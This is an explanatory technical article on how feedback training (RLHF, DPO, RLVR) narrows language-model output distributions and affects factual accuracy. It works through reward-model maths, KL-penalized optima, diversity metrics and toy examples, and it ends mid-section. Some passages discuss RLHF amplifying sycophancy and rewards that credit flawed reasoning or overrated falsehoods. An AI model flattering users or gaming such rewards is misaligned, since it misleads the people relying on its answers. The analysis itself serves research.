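# How feedback-based training shapes the output distributions of language models, and what it does to factual accuracy

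## Output distributions, feedback signals and the measures used

A large language model is a program that generates text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, then on feedback, which consists of judgements by people or machines of how good its responses are. This later training turned text predictors into usable assistants. It also changes how a model spreads its probability over possible answers, usually by concentrating it on fewer of them. The effect on factual accuracy is mixed, because nonsense mostly disappears but false statements that sound right often remain.

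Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the response ends. Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response, so the model implicitly assigns a probability to every possible response. These probabilities are the model's output distribution for that prompt.

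Suppose a model that has only been pretrained receives the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and gives 40% probability to "Canberra", 30% to "Sydney", 10% to "Melbourne", 5% to "I don't know" and 15% to a list of further quiz questions (these numbers are invented). The model might produce such a list because quiz questions on web pages often come in lists. Each response is one draw from this distribution. If a hundred users ask the question, about forty will get "Canberra" and about thirty will get "Sydney", so a single conversation is weak evidence about the model's output distribution.

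Real distributions cover far more responses, because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", count as separate responses. They also depend on sampling settings. Lowering the temperature during sampling shifts probability to responses that were already likely. Any measurement of spread therefore depends on both the model and its settings.

### The training stages

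Pretraining adjusts a model to assign high probability to each next token in its training text, producing the base model. This objective depends only on what people write, not on whether it is true. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) illustrate the difficulty with a misconception that half of people believe. Developers want the model to contain information about the misconception, but they don't want it to assert the misconception in half of its answers to questions about it.

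All training after pretraining is called post-training. The standard recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. For InstructGPT, contractors wrote the examples, and the training set covered about 13,000 prompts. SFT would remove most of the quiz lists from the Canberra example, because contractors answer questions instead of adding more questions. But SFT doesn't involve judging the model's own output.

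That judgement enters with comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons at a time. They then fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The Bradley-Terry model links the numbers to the choices. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$ with rewards $r$,

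$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A gap of 0 between the rewards means even odds, a gap of 1 means that raters choose $A$ 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over all the pairs. Only differences enter the formula. Adding ten points to every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so the scale has no point at which a response starts to count as true, or even as acceptable.

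In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The process maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $y$ is a response it generates, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. A small $\beta$ means strong pressure towards reward. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only near the distribution that supplied its training data, and without a penalty the model can collapse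 onto single high-reward answers. The objective's optimum can be written exactly, and much of the theory of narrowing is based on it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, does not use a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward of a response and puts that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward gap is $0.1 \times \ln 4 \approx 0.14$, which corresponds to a 53% preference. The loss is still high, so training continues to widen the gap. Each update raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with larger changes for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. In its basic form, DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas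 RLHF scores fresh samples from the model as it changes.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name in *Tülu 3*, an open post-training recipe that used roughly 30,000 prompts for this step. Their program compared the final answer to a school mathematics problem with the known one, and checked whether responses followed instructions such as a length limit. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the objective in the same form as the RLHF formula above, with a reward of 0 or 1 in place of the learned score. Many current systems optimize it with GRPO, an algorithm that draws several responses to the same prompt and scores each relative to the others.

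Recent recipes chain these stages together. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI that go through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. It also describes a branch called RL-Zero, which applies RLVR directly to the base model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that the reasoning and instruction-following versions share a first round of SFT on worked reasoning, after which the instruction-following version gets a further round of its own. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that the RL stage has no KL penalty. Olmo 3 matters to researchers mainly because its developers published a checkpoint after each stage, so anyone can measure what each stage did. Such openness is unusual. In November 2024, Lambert and colleagues found that no model in the top 50 of a leading public chatbot ranking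 had released its post-training data.

### Where the feedback comes from

The formulas are the same whatever the source of the reward, but the source matters a great deal for factual accuracy because training can only act on differences that the source can detect.

About 40 contractors rated responses for InstructGPT, using the prompt, the candidate responses and written instructions. Customers had written most of the prompts, so the raters had to infer what the customer wanted. Two raters agreed about 73% of the time. When aims conflicted, Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, and asked raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. Raters can in principle look up a claim, but that takes time, and they bring their own biases.

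Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down know what they wanted, and some later find out whether the advice worked. But they tend to click right after the response, without an alternative to compare it with. Someone who asked because they didn't know the answer will also have trouble judging the response.

Developers can replace human raters with another language model that compares responses against a written rubric, which is faster and costs less. Unless developers give this AI judge a search tool or a reference answer, it can use only the text and what it learned in training, so it will probably approve the same misconceptions that it would produce.

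Programs give stricter and narrower feedback. A unit test runs generated code on chosen inputs and checks whether the outputs are right. An answer checker compares a final answer with a stored one. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, says such checks eliminate the subjectivity of human preferences. That is fair for grading, but somebody still chooses which problems to grade. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) makes the stronger claim that verifiable rewards push a model towards "genuine procedural understanding". Its sample code gives a reward of 1 if the extracted final number matches and 0 if it doesn't. A faulty derivation that reaches the right number therefore gets the full reward, so the reward alone can't support the claim.

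Training with a checker also does little for facts the checker doesn't cover. When Lambert and colleagues added RLVR to their 8-billion-parameter model, its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6. No checker had rewarded answers about little-known people and things, and the model's score on PopQA, which tests these, went from 29.3 to 29.1.

### True, plausible but false, implausible

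The answers in the Canberra example fall into three classes. "Canberra" is true. "Sydney" and "Melbourne" are plausible but false. They have the right form, and a reader needs outside knowledge to reject them. The list of quiz questions is implausible, since anyone who can read the question can see that it isn't an answer. "I don't know" makes no claim about Australia, so it counts separately as an abstention.

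Suppose no rater looks anything up, one in five knows Australia's capital, and the rest toss a coin between Canberra and Sydney. Canberra then beats Sydney in 60% of comparisons, because the 20% who know choose it, as do half of the other 80%. Suppose it also beats the quiz list 99% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, Canberra's reward gap is $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.4$ over Sydney and $\ln(99/1) \approx 4.6$ over the quiz list. The raters' signal against nonsense is therefore about eleven times as strong as their signal against a falsehood.

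The feedback signal can also favour the false answer. If seven in ten of the uninformed raters choose Sydney because it is more famous, Canberra wins only 44% of the comparisons and Sydney gets the higher reward. More data of the same kind would not help, because the reward model would only fit the raters' error more closely.

The table shows a limiting case in which the judge rejects the quiz list and rates all the other responses equally. Training removes the quiz list and leaves the other responses in the same proportions to one another as before.

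| Response | Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | true | 40% | 47% |
| "Sydney" | plausible but false | 30% | 35% |
| "Melbourne" | plausible but false | 10% | 12% |
| "I don't know" | abstention | 5% | 6% |
| Further quiz questions | implausible | 15% | 0% |

A test that counts correct answers would correctly show an improvement. But a user is now also more likely to get the name of a wrong city (47%, up from 40%), and the model no longer produces the output that nobody would have believed.

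### Measuring spread

Entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one response is certain. In the table it falls from 2.0 bits, the value for four equally likely responses, to 1.65 bits, the value for about three. With text, however, entropy counts rewordings as different responses, so a model that always answers "Canberra" but spreads that answer over fifty different sentences has high entropy.

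Embedding-based measures are intended to compare responses by meaning. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, with texts of similar meaning placed close together. The most common measure is the average distance over all pairs of responses. If two of three responses are identical and the third is at distance 0.6 from both, the pairwise distances are 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and the average is 0.4.

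The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) proposed in *The Vendi Score*, converts similarity into an effective number of distinct responses. For $n$ responses, take the $n \times n$ matrix of pairwise similarities (1 for identical, 0 for unrelated), divide it by $n$, and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which sum to one. The score is

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\Big),$$

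and it runs from 1, when all the responses are the same, to $n$, when none resembles another. For a sample of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares, with no similarity between the two kinds, the eigenvalues that count are 0.9 and 0.1 and the score is 1.38. An even split would score 2. Among real responses, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 per prompt from the Olmo 3 base model and found about 3.4 effective responses on average over 15 tasks.

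The choice of diversity measure affects the result. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 measures on datasets whose diversity they had deliberately varied. They advise against using average pairwise distance, which did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score, and whose performance changed with the embedding model. Their datasets held 10,000 items each, so the ranking may not hold for 16 answers to one question.

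None of these measures accounts for whether responses are true. An embedding model may well place "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney" close together because the sentences are nearly identical. If it puts their similarity at 0.9, an even mixture of the two has a Vendi score of 1.2 instead of 2, so a model that switches between a true answer and a false one appears to have almost no diversity. Losing diversity can also be good if the lost responses were wrong. Where answers can be checked, Karouzos and colleagues therefore compute diversity both over all responses and over the correct ones alone.

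### Measuring accuracy

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each draw has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer, "Canberra", the chance of at least one success in four draws is $1 - 0.6^4 = 87\%$. The measure favors models whose answers vary between draws. A model that is always right on six problems out of ten and always wrong on the other four scores 60% at any $k$, while one that is right 40% of the time on every problem scores 40% at $k = 1$ and approaches 100% as $k$ grows. But someone has to pick out the correct answer from the samples, and a person who asks only once gets pass@1. Majority voting, which picks the most frequent answer, fails when that answer is false. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that it lowered accuracy for every model.

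The hallucination rate is the share of responses that present a plausible falsehood as fact. In the right-hand column of the table, it is 47% of all responses or 50% of those that attempt an answer, so reports of the rate should state the denominator. Ouyang and colleagues used a different definition when they reported 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3, its base model. In tasks such as summarization, they counted information absent from the supplied text, so their figures include true additions and exclude falsehoods copied from the text.

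The abstention rate, the share of responses that decline to answer, is 6% in the same column. It has to be reported with the hallucination rate, because a model that always abstains never hallucinates. Ouyang and colleagues accounted for this by reporting how often answers were truthful and, separately, how often they were both truthful and informative. When they told the models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, the feedback-trained models tended more than GPT-3 to give truthful but uninformative answers.

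Calibration error measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Evaluators group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 45 (75%) right, a gap of 15 points, and gives 40 answers at 50% confidence and gets 20 right, a gap of zero. The calibration error is $0.6 \times 15 = 9$ points. Evaluators can use either the confidence stated in the response or the answer's probability in the output distribution. In the second case, narrowing the distribution directly changes the measured confidence. A model that gives the wrong answer "Sydney" in 99 draws out of 100 has an implied confidence of 99% in that answer, however cautious its wording.

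## What the training objective implies about the final distribution

For a given reward function, exactly one distribution maximizes the RLHF objective of expected reward minus the KL penalty, and its formula is easy to derive. Training may not reach that distribution, because runs stop early and a network can't represent every distribution. But the formula shows which changes in the model's outputs follow from the objective and which need another explanation.

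### Deriving the optimum

For a fixed prompt, the objective is a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

The candidate for the optimum comes from multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

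To check it, solve this equation for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln Z + \beta \ln(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, and substitute that into the objective. The reference probabilities cancel, leaving

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so $J$ is largest at $\pi = \pi^*$. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) also concludes from this identity that if a network can't represent $\pi^*$, its best available distribution is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$.

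Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}.$$

Two responses with equal reward therefore keep the same probability ratio they had in the reference model, whatever the value of $\beta$. A response with a lower reward becomes less likely relative to one with a higher reward, by a factor that grows exponentially with the gap between their rewards. Its probability stays above zero unless it was zero in the reference model.

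### Four answers to one question

Suppose a base model has four possible answers to a question: a common correct one, a rare correct one, a plausible falsehood and some nonsense. Let $\beta = 0.2$. The table gives the optimum for two sets of rewards, which differ only in the score of the falsehood.

| Answer | Base | Reward | Optimum | Reward if raters slightly prefer the falsehood | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
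| Common correct | 0.30 | 1 | 0.547 | 1 | 0.283 |
| Rare correct | 0.10 | 1 | 0.182 | 1 | 0.094 |
| Plausible falsehood | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.268 | 1.1 | 0.622 |
| Nonsense | 0.20 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.001 |

When the falsehood scores 0.8, the multipliers are $e^5 \approx 148$ for the correct answers, $e^4 \approx 55$ for the falsehood and 1 for the nonsense. Accuracy rises from 40% to 73%, and entropy falls from 1.85 to 1.45 bits. The common correct answer remains three times as likely as the rare one.

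A model that always gave the common correct answer would get more reward than this optimum, 1 instead of 0.94. But its KL penalty would also be larger, so its $J$ would be 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the optimum. The unchanged base model has a $J$ of 0.72.

When the falsehood scores 1.1, nonsense still nearly disappears and entropy falls further, to 1.28 bits, but accuracy drops to 38%. The reward gap behind this drop is only 0.1, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that raters choose the falsehood over a correct answer 52.5% of the time. The correct answers lose probability even though their rewards haven't changed, because a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $\beta \ln Z$, which rises from 0.88 with the first set of rewards to 1.01 with the second.

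The harm from the misrating depends on $\beta$. As $\beta$ decreases from very large values, accuracy first rises from the base model's 40% to a peak of 44% near $\beta = 0.7$, because the drop in nonsense outweighs the effect of the raters' small error. Accuracy then falls back below 40% at about $\beta = 0.25$ and reaches 12% at $\beta = 0.05$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in an exact calculation with five outputs, where the training score overrated two rare outputs of low quality. As optimization pressure increased, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then fell to 0.40. Neither that calculation nor the table involves a language model, but the calculation shows that a flawed score is enough to cause the reversal, even with perfect optimization.

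The optimum can be broader than the base model. If the base model gave 90% of its probability to one nonsensical answer and 5% to each of two correct answers, the same $\beta$ and a reward of 1 for correct answers would raise entropy from 0.57 to 1.26 bits. The optimum is narrower when the base model spreads its probability widely and the reward favors a small part of it.

### When a trait becomes more common

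The same calculation works for any trait of a response, such as being correct, being long or agreeing with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, express the change as a covariance. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. In the notation used here,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}.$$

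The average of $g$ under the optimum is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{r/\beta}]/Z$, where $Z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{r/\beta}]$. Subtracting the base model's average, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$, leaves $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, e^{r/\beta})/Z$. A trait therefore increases exactly when it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$ under the base model.

For a trait that is either present or absent, the change equals $p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)/Z$, where $p$ is the trait's share in the base model, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{r/\beta}$ among responses with and without it. If the trait is correctness and the falsehood scores 1.1, then $m_1$ is 148 and $m_0$, averaged over the falsehood and the nonsense, is 163. The formula gives a change of −2.3 percentage points, which matches the table.

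Correct answers nevertheless have a higher ordinary mean reward, 1 compared with 0.73 for wrong answers, whose mean is lowered by the nonsense. When $\beta$ is large, the change in a trait is approximately $\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, r)/\beta$, so mean rewards determine its direction and accuracy rises. When $\beta$ is small, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring responses, and a single overrated falsehood can outweigh any amount of badly rated nonsense. A reward model that scores true answers higher on average can therefore lower accuracy. Shapira and colleagues point out that the direction of change can reverse in this way as optimization pressure increases.

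The factor $p(1-p)$ is small when the base model strongly favors one answer, so feedback changes its accuracy less. If the base model gives a correct answer 99% of the time and the falsehood 1%, the same misrating with $\beta = 0.2$ lowers accuracy only to 98.4%. At least at moderate pressure, feedback of this kind does the most damage on questions where the base model's probability is more evenly split between the two answers. With a small enough $\beta$, the falsehood would become the more likely answer here too.

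Developers can also use a reward model without training on it. In best-of-$N$ sampling, software draws $N$ responses from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues derive a matching formula,

$$\mathbb{E}_{N}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = N\, \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big),$$

where $U(y)$ is the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher than $y$. A response at the 90th percentile of reward has $U = 0.9$. It wins if all $N-1$ of its competitors score lower, which happens with probability $0.9^{N-1}$. Unlike the formula for the training optimum, this one describes the procedure exactly, provided that ties in reward are negligible.

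The two correct answers in the table tie, so we calculate the example's accuracy directly. With $N = 4$ and a reward of 1.1 for the falsehood, best-of-$N$ returns the falsehood whenever it appears among the four draws, which happens $1 - 0.6^4 = 87\%$ of the time, so accuracy is 13%. With a reward of 0.8 for the falsehood, accuracy is 87%. Best-of-$N$ uses only the ranking of the rewards, so an advantage of 0.1 for the falsehood lowers accuracy as much as an advantage of 10. The training optimum depends on the size of the gap, and its accuracy falls less, from 73% to 38%, when the falsehood's reward rises from 0.8 to 1.1.

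### Training as an update on evidence

The formula for the optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result to give a new probability. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the optimum as a Bayesian update, with the base model as the prior and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence about each response. Without the KL term, the best distribution would give all its probability to the top-scoring responses, even with perfect exploration or a perfect reward function. With the KL term, training updates the base model's whole distribution instead of searching for one best response.

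This view is useful because it separates two kinds of failure. Developers can specify the wrong target distribution, or training can fail to reach the right one. The falsehood's 62% share in the table is a fault in the target, so a better training algorithm would only bring the model closer to 62%.

In the Bayesian reading, $\beta$ determines how many times each reward is counted as if it were independent evidence. Since $e^{r/\beta}$ is $e^r$ raised to the power $1/\beta$, a $\beta$ of 0.2 counts each reward five times. The raters' slight preference for the falsehood multiplies its odds against the correct answers by 1.1 when counted once and by 1.65 when counted five times. At $\beta = 0.001$, the same preference is counted a thousand times. One weak observation doesn't justify this repeated counting, so the update can be badly overconfident even though it has the form of Bayes' rule.

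Not everyone accepts that the base model should be treated as a prior. In a comment on the Alignment Forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader called staying close to the original distribution "more of a hack" and preferred to specify the real goal more accurately and then optimize it. If variety is useful because someone will try several answers, training could reward solving the problem after earlier attempts have failed, which would encourage useful variation. Korbak and colleagues counter that a full distribution lets developers measure a model's uncertainty. Both points have some force for facts. The probabilities a base model assigns to "Canberra" and "Sydney" as Australia's capital carry information about its uncertainty, but they also partly reflect how often people write the wrong answer.

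Korbak and colleagues also mention that expected reward during RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, which their account doesn't explain. The formula does give this relation in a simple case. If rewards under the base model are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the optimum's expected reward exceeds the base model's by exactly $s\sqrt{2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The observation is therefore compatible with training that moves along the family of optima, though other paths could produce it too.

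*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise treats feedback training as a way of conditioning a predictor. A related view is that training selects a character the base model can already play. A model trained on human writing has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, so its output distribution is a mixture of theirs. Suppose that on some question it answers half the time like a careful expert, who is right 90% of the time, and half the time like a confident amateur, who is right 40% of the time. If correct answers score 1 and false ones 1.1, then at $\beta = 0.2$ the amateur's share of the mixture rises to 57%, and accuracy falls from 65% to 53%. This drop comes entirely from changing the probabilities of answers the model could already give.

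However, the objective doesn't imply a consistent character. Its optimum applies to each prompt separately, so a perfectly trained model could answer medical questions like the expert and history questions like the amateur, if those answers score best. One character will carry over across prompts only if the network generalizes by changing which writer it imitates, instead of learning separate behaviors for separate topics. Only experiments can show whether networks do this.

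### When raters disagree

On a matter of taste, the best distribution might be one that reflects how opinion is divided. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) adopt this standard in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and call it preference matching. Under this standard, each response should have probability proportional to $e^{r(y)}$. If 60% of raters prefer coffee to tea, a model choosing between them should recommend coffee 60% of the time.

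RLHF generally doesn't meet this standard, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly. For two responses, the optimal model's odds are the reference model's odds multiplied by the raters' odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. The result matches the raters only if $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model gives both responses the same probability. If the reference model recommends coffee 10% of the time, then at $\beta = 1$ the trained model recommends it 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer it. If the reference model is neutral but $\beta$ is 0.2, the trained model recommends coffee 88% of the time. Without any penalty, the trained model would always give the majority's preferred response, even if the majority were only 51%.

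Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse, in which minority preferences effectively vanish. With a KL penalty, complete collapse requires a reference model that already gives one of two responses 0% or 100% of the probability. They drew pairs of responses from two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the reference model gave nearly all of the probability to one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is the cause, since the probability of a response shrinks with every extra token. This weakens the evidence that opinions are lost, because an opinion's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings.

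Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, which they prove is the only term that achieves preference matching, apart from additions that don't affect the result. Applied directly to OPT-1.3B, it produced gibberish. Perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability of a token, was about 2,344, compared with 7 for ordinary RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and a reward model trained on sensible text can't score them reliably. The KL penalty had prevented much of this nonsense by keeping the model close to the reference model.

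A revised version applies the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference model. This version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. In the same Llama comparison, however, its responses were less varied, with a reported entropy of 0.79, compared with 1.05 for ordinary RLHF.

Preference matching is a poor standard for factual questions, because a model that matched raters' preferences would assert a misconception about as often as raters believe it. Xiao and colleagues apply the standard only to prompts without a single correct answer.

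### Whether the objective calls for few answers

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that narrowing comes from the objective. They conclude that, under usual settings, even a perfect training run with unlimited computing power and good data would produce a concentrated distribution.

Small differences in reward can cause mode collapse despite KL regularization. At $\beta = 0.001$, reportedly a common value, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as another that was equally likely before training. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes that KL regularization prevents mode collapse, because every response keeps a probability above zero. Both derivations are correct, but a response with a probability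 of $10^{-43}$ will practically never be sampled, so whether the distribution collapses in practice depends on the size of $\beta$ relative to the reward gaps.

The other part concerns equal rewards, the usual case when a program checks answers. The ratio between the probabilities of a rare correct answer and a common one then stays fixed at every $\beta$, so the objective neither adds nor removes variety among correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as collapse because they call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. By that definition, the base model in the four-answer example, with its ratio of three to one, is not multimodal even before training.

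Dymetman shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, the optimum approaches the base model with rejected responses removed as $\beta$ approaches zero. He calls this the filtered model. In the four-answer example, a reliable checker would leave 75% for the common correct answer and 25% for the rare one. The ideal optimum therefore can't be the cause of any loss of variety among a trained model's correct answers.

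The filter removes only the errors that the checker detects. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that equal rewards from a verifier don't establish that responses are equally correct. If the checker also accepts the plausible falsehood, the filtered model gives the right answer half the time and the falsehood the other half. A KL penalty limits how far the model moves but doesn't guarantee that the model becomes more accurate.

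Researchers disagree about whether a different penalty would help. The usual term, often called reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own responses. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it penalizes a model for dropping anything the reference model would produce, and many researchers expect it to preserve variety. GX-Chen and colleagues show that with this penalty the optimum becomes

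$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities sum to one. When $\beta$ is small, this distribution is concentrated too. In the four-answer example with the falsehood at 1.1 and $\beta = 0.2$, it gives about 35% to the correct answers, 62% to the falsehood and 3% to nonsense. The same $\beta$ doesn't mean the same pressure under both penalties, but forward KL clearly doesn't rescue the truth from a misrating.

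Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues instead blame reverse KL for the loss of diversity and train towards the filtered model directly. Li et al. (*The Choice of Divergence*, 2026) also argue that the penalty matters. Their method draws samples from the initial model to keep its range of solutions, and it improved both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and on writing database queries.

These positions can be reconciled. If a network can represent the target exactly and training finds it, the target alone determines the final distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues analyse this case. If the network can't represent the target, the result also depends on how the objective measures distance from it, because that determines which approximation scores best. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate distribution is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct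 outputs in nearly their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. Once $\beta$ falls below about 0.06, the concentrated distribution scores higher on the objective, because its extra five points of accuracy outweigh its larger penalty. Dymetman therefore argues that real networks under strong pressure will drift towards a few safe answers. His toy examples make the mechanism plausible, but they can't show how strong the effect is in a large model.

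GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the target instead. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes every response whose reward exceeds a threshold and raises the rewards of the rarer ones just enough to make all of them equally likely at the optimum. With the falsehood at 0.8 and a threshold of 0.9, each correct answer in the example would get 40%. The researchers report gains in both quality and diversity for language models and for models that design molecules. Like other methods that rely on a reward, MARA can't exclude a falsehood that the reward overrates. If the falsehood scored 1.1, it would pass the threshold too, and each of the three answers would get a third.

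### Training without a penalty

All of these results assume a penalty, and several also assume that training reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues explicitly assume that the model can represent any distribution and that training finds the best one. Shapira and colleagues also assume a reward model fitted to unlimited data. In practice, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models*, an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a set distance.

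Many recent recipes have no such penalty. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert lists the large Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as examples. He also discusses his own group's work on TMax, a recipe for models that operate a computer through text commands. A small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so the final version uses $\beta = 0$.

At $\beta = 0$ the formula no longer applies. Dymetman shows that with rewards of 0 and 1 there are then infinitely many optima. A model that always gives the same correct answer scores as well as one that keeps the base model's full range of correct answers. Maximizing expected reward therefore permits collapse among equally rewarded answers but doesn't favour it, and any pressure toward collapse has to come from the way training samples responses and updates the model. This conflicts with *Expected Return Causes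 Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which attributes the pressure to the maximization of expected reward and treats the KL term as only a counterweight.

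## How repeated sampling and updating narrow the distribution

The optimum of the KL-penalized objective keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions, but training works toward that optimum through many small updates, each based on a handful of sampled answers. The usual kind of update favors the more common of two correct answers, even when both earn the same reward.

### A single update

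Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients, a family of methods that includes GRPO. For each prompt, the software samples several answers and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The software then adjusts the network to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

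Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.3, a second correct answer with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.6. A checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for the wrong one. A group of eight samples might contain the common correct answer twice, the rare one once, and the wrong one five times. The average score is then 0.375, so every correct sample has an advantage of 0.625. Each correct sample has the same weight in the update, so the common answer, which was sampled twice, gets twice as much reinforcement as the rare one.

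Averaged over many groups, the push on an answer's logit equals the answer's probability times its advantage. Logits are raw scores, which the network turns into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. The last column shows the probabilities after one large step.

| Answer | Probability | Advantage | Average push | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
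| Common correct | 0.30 | +0.6 | +0.18 | 0.383 |
| Rare correct | 0.10 | +0.6 | +0.06 | 0.113 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | −0.4 | −0.24 | 0.504 |

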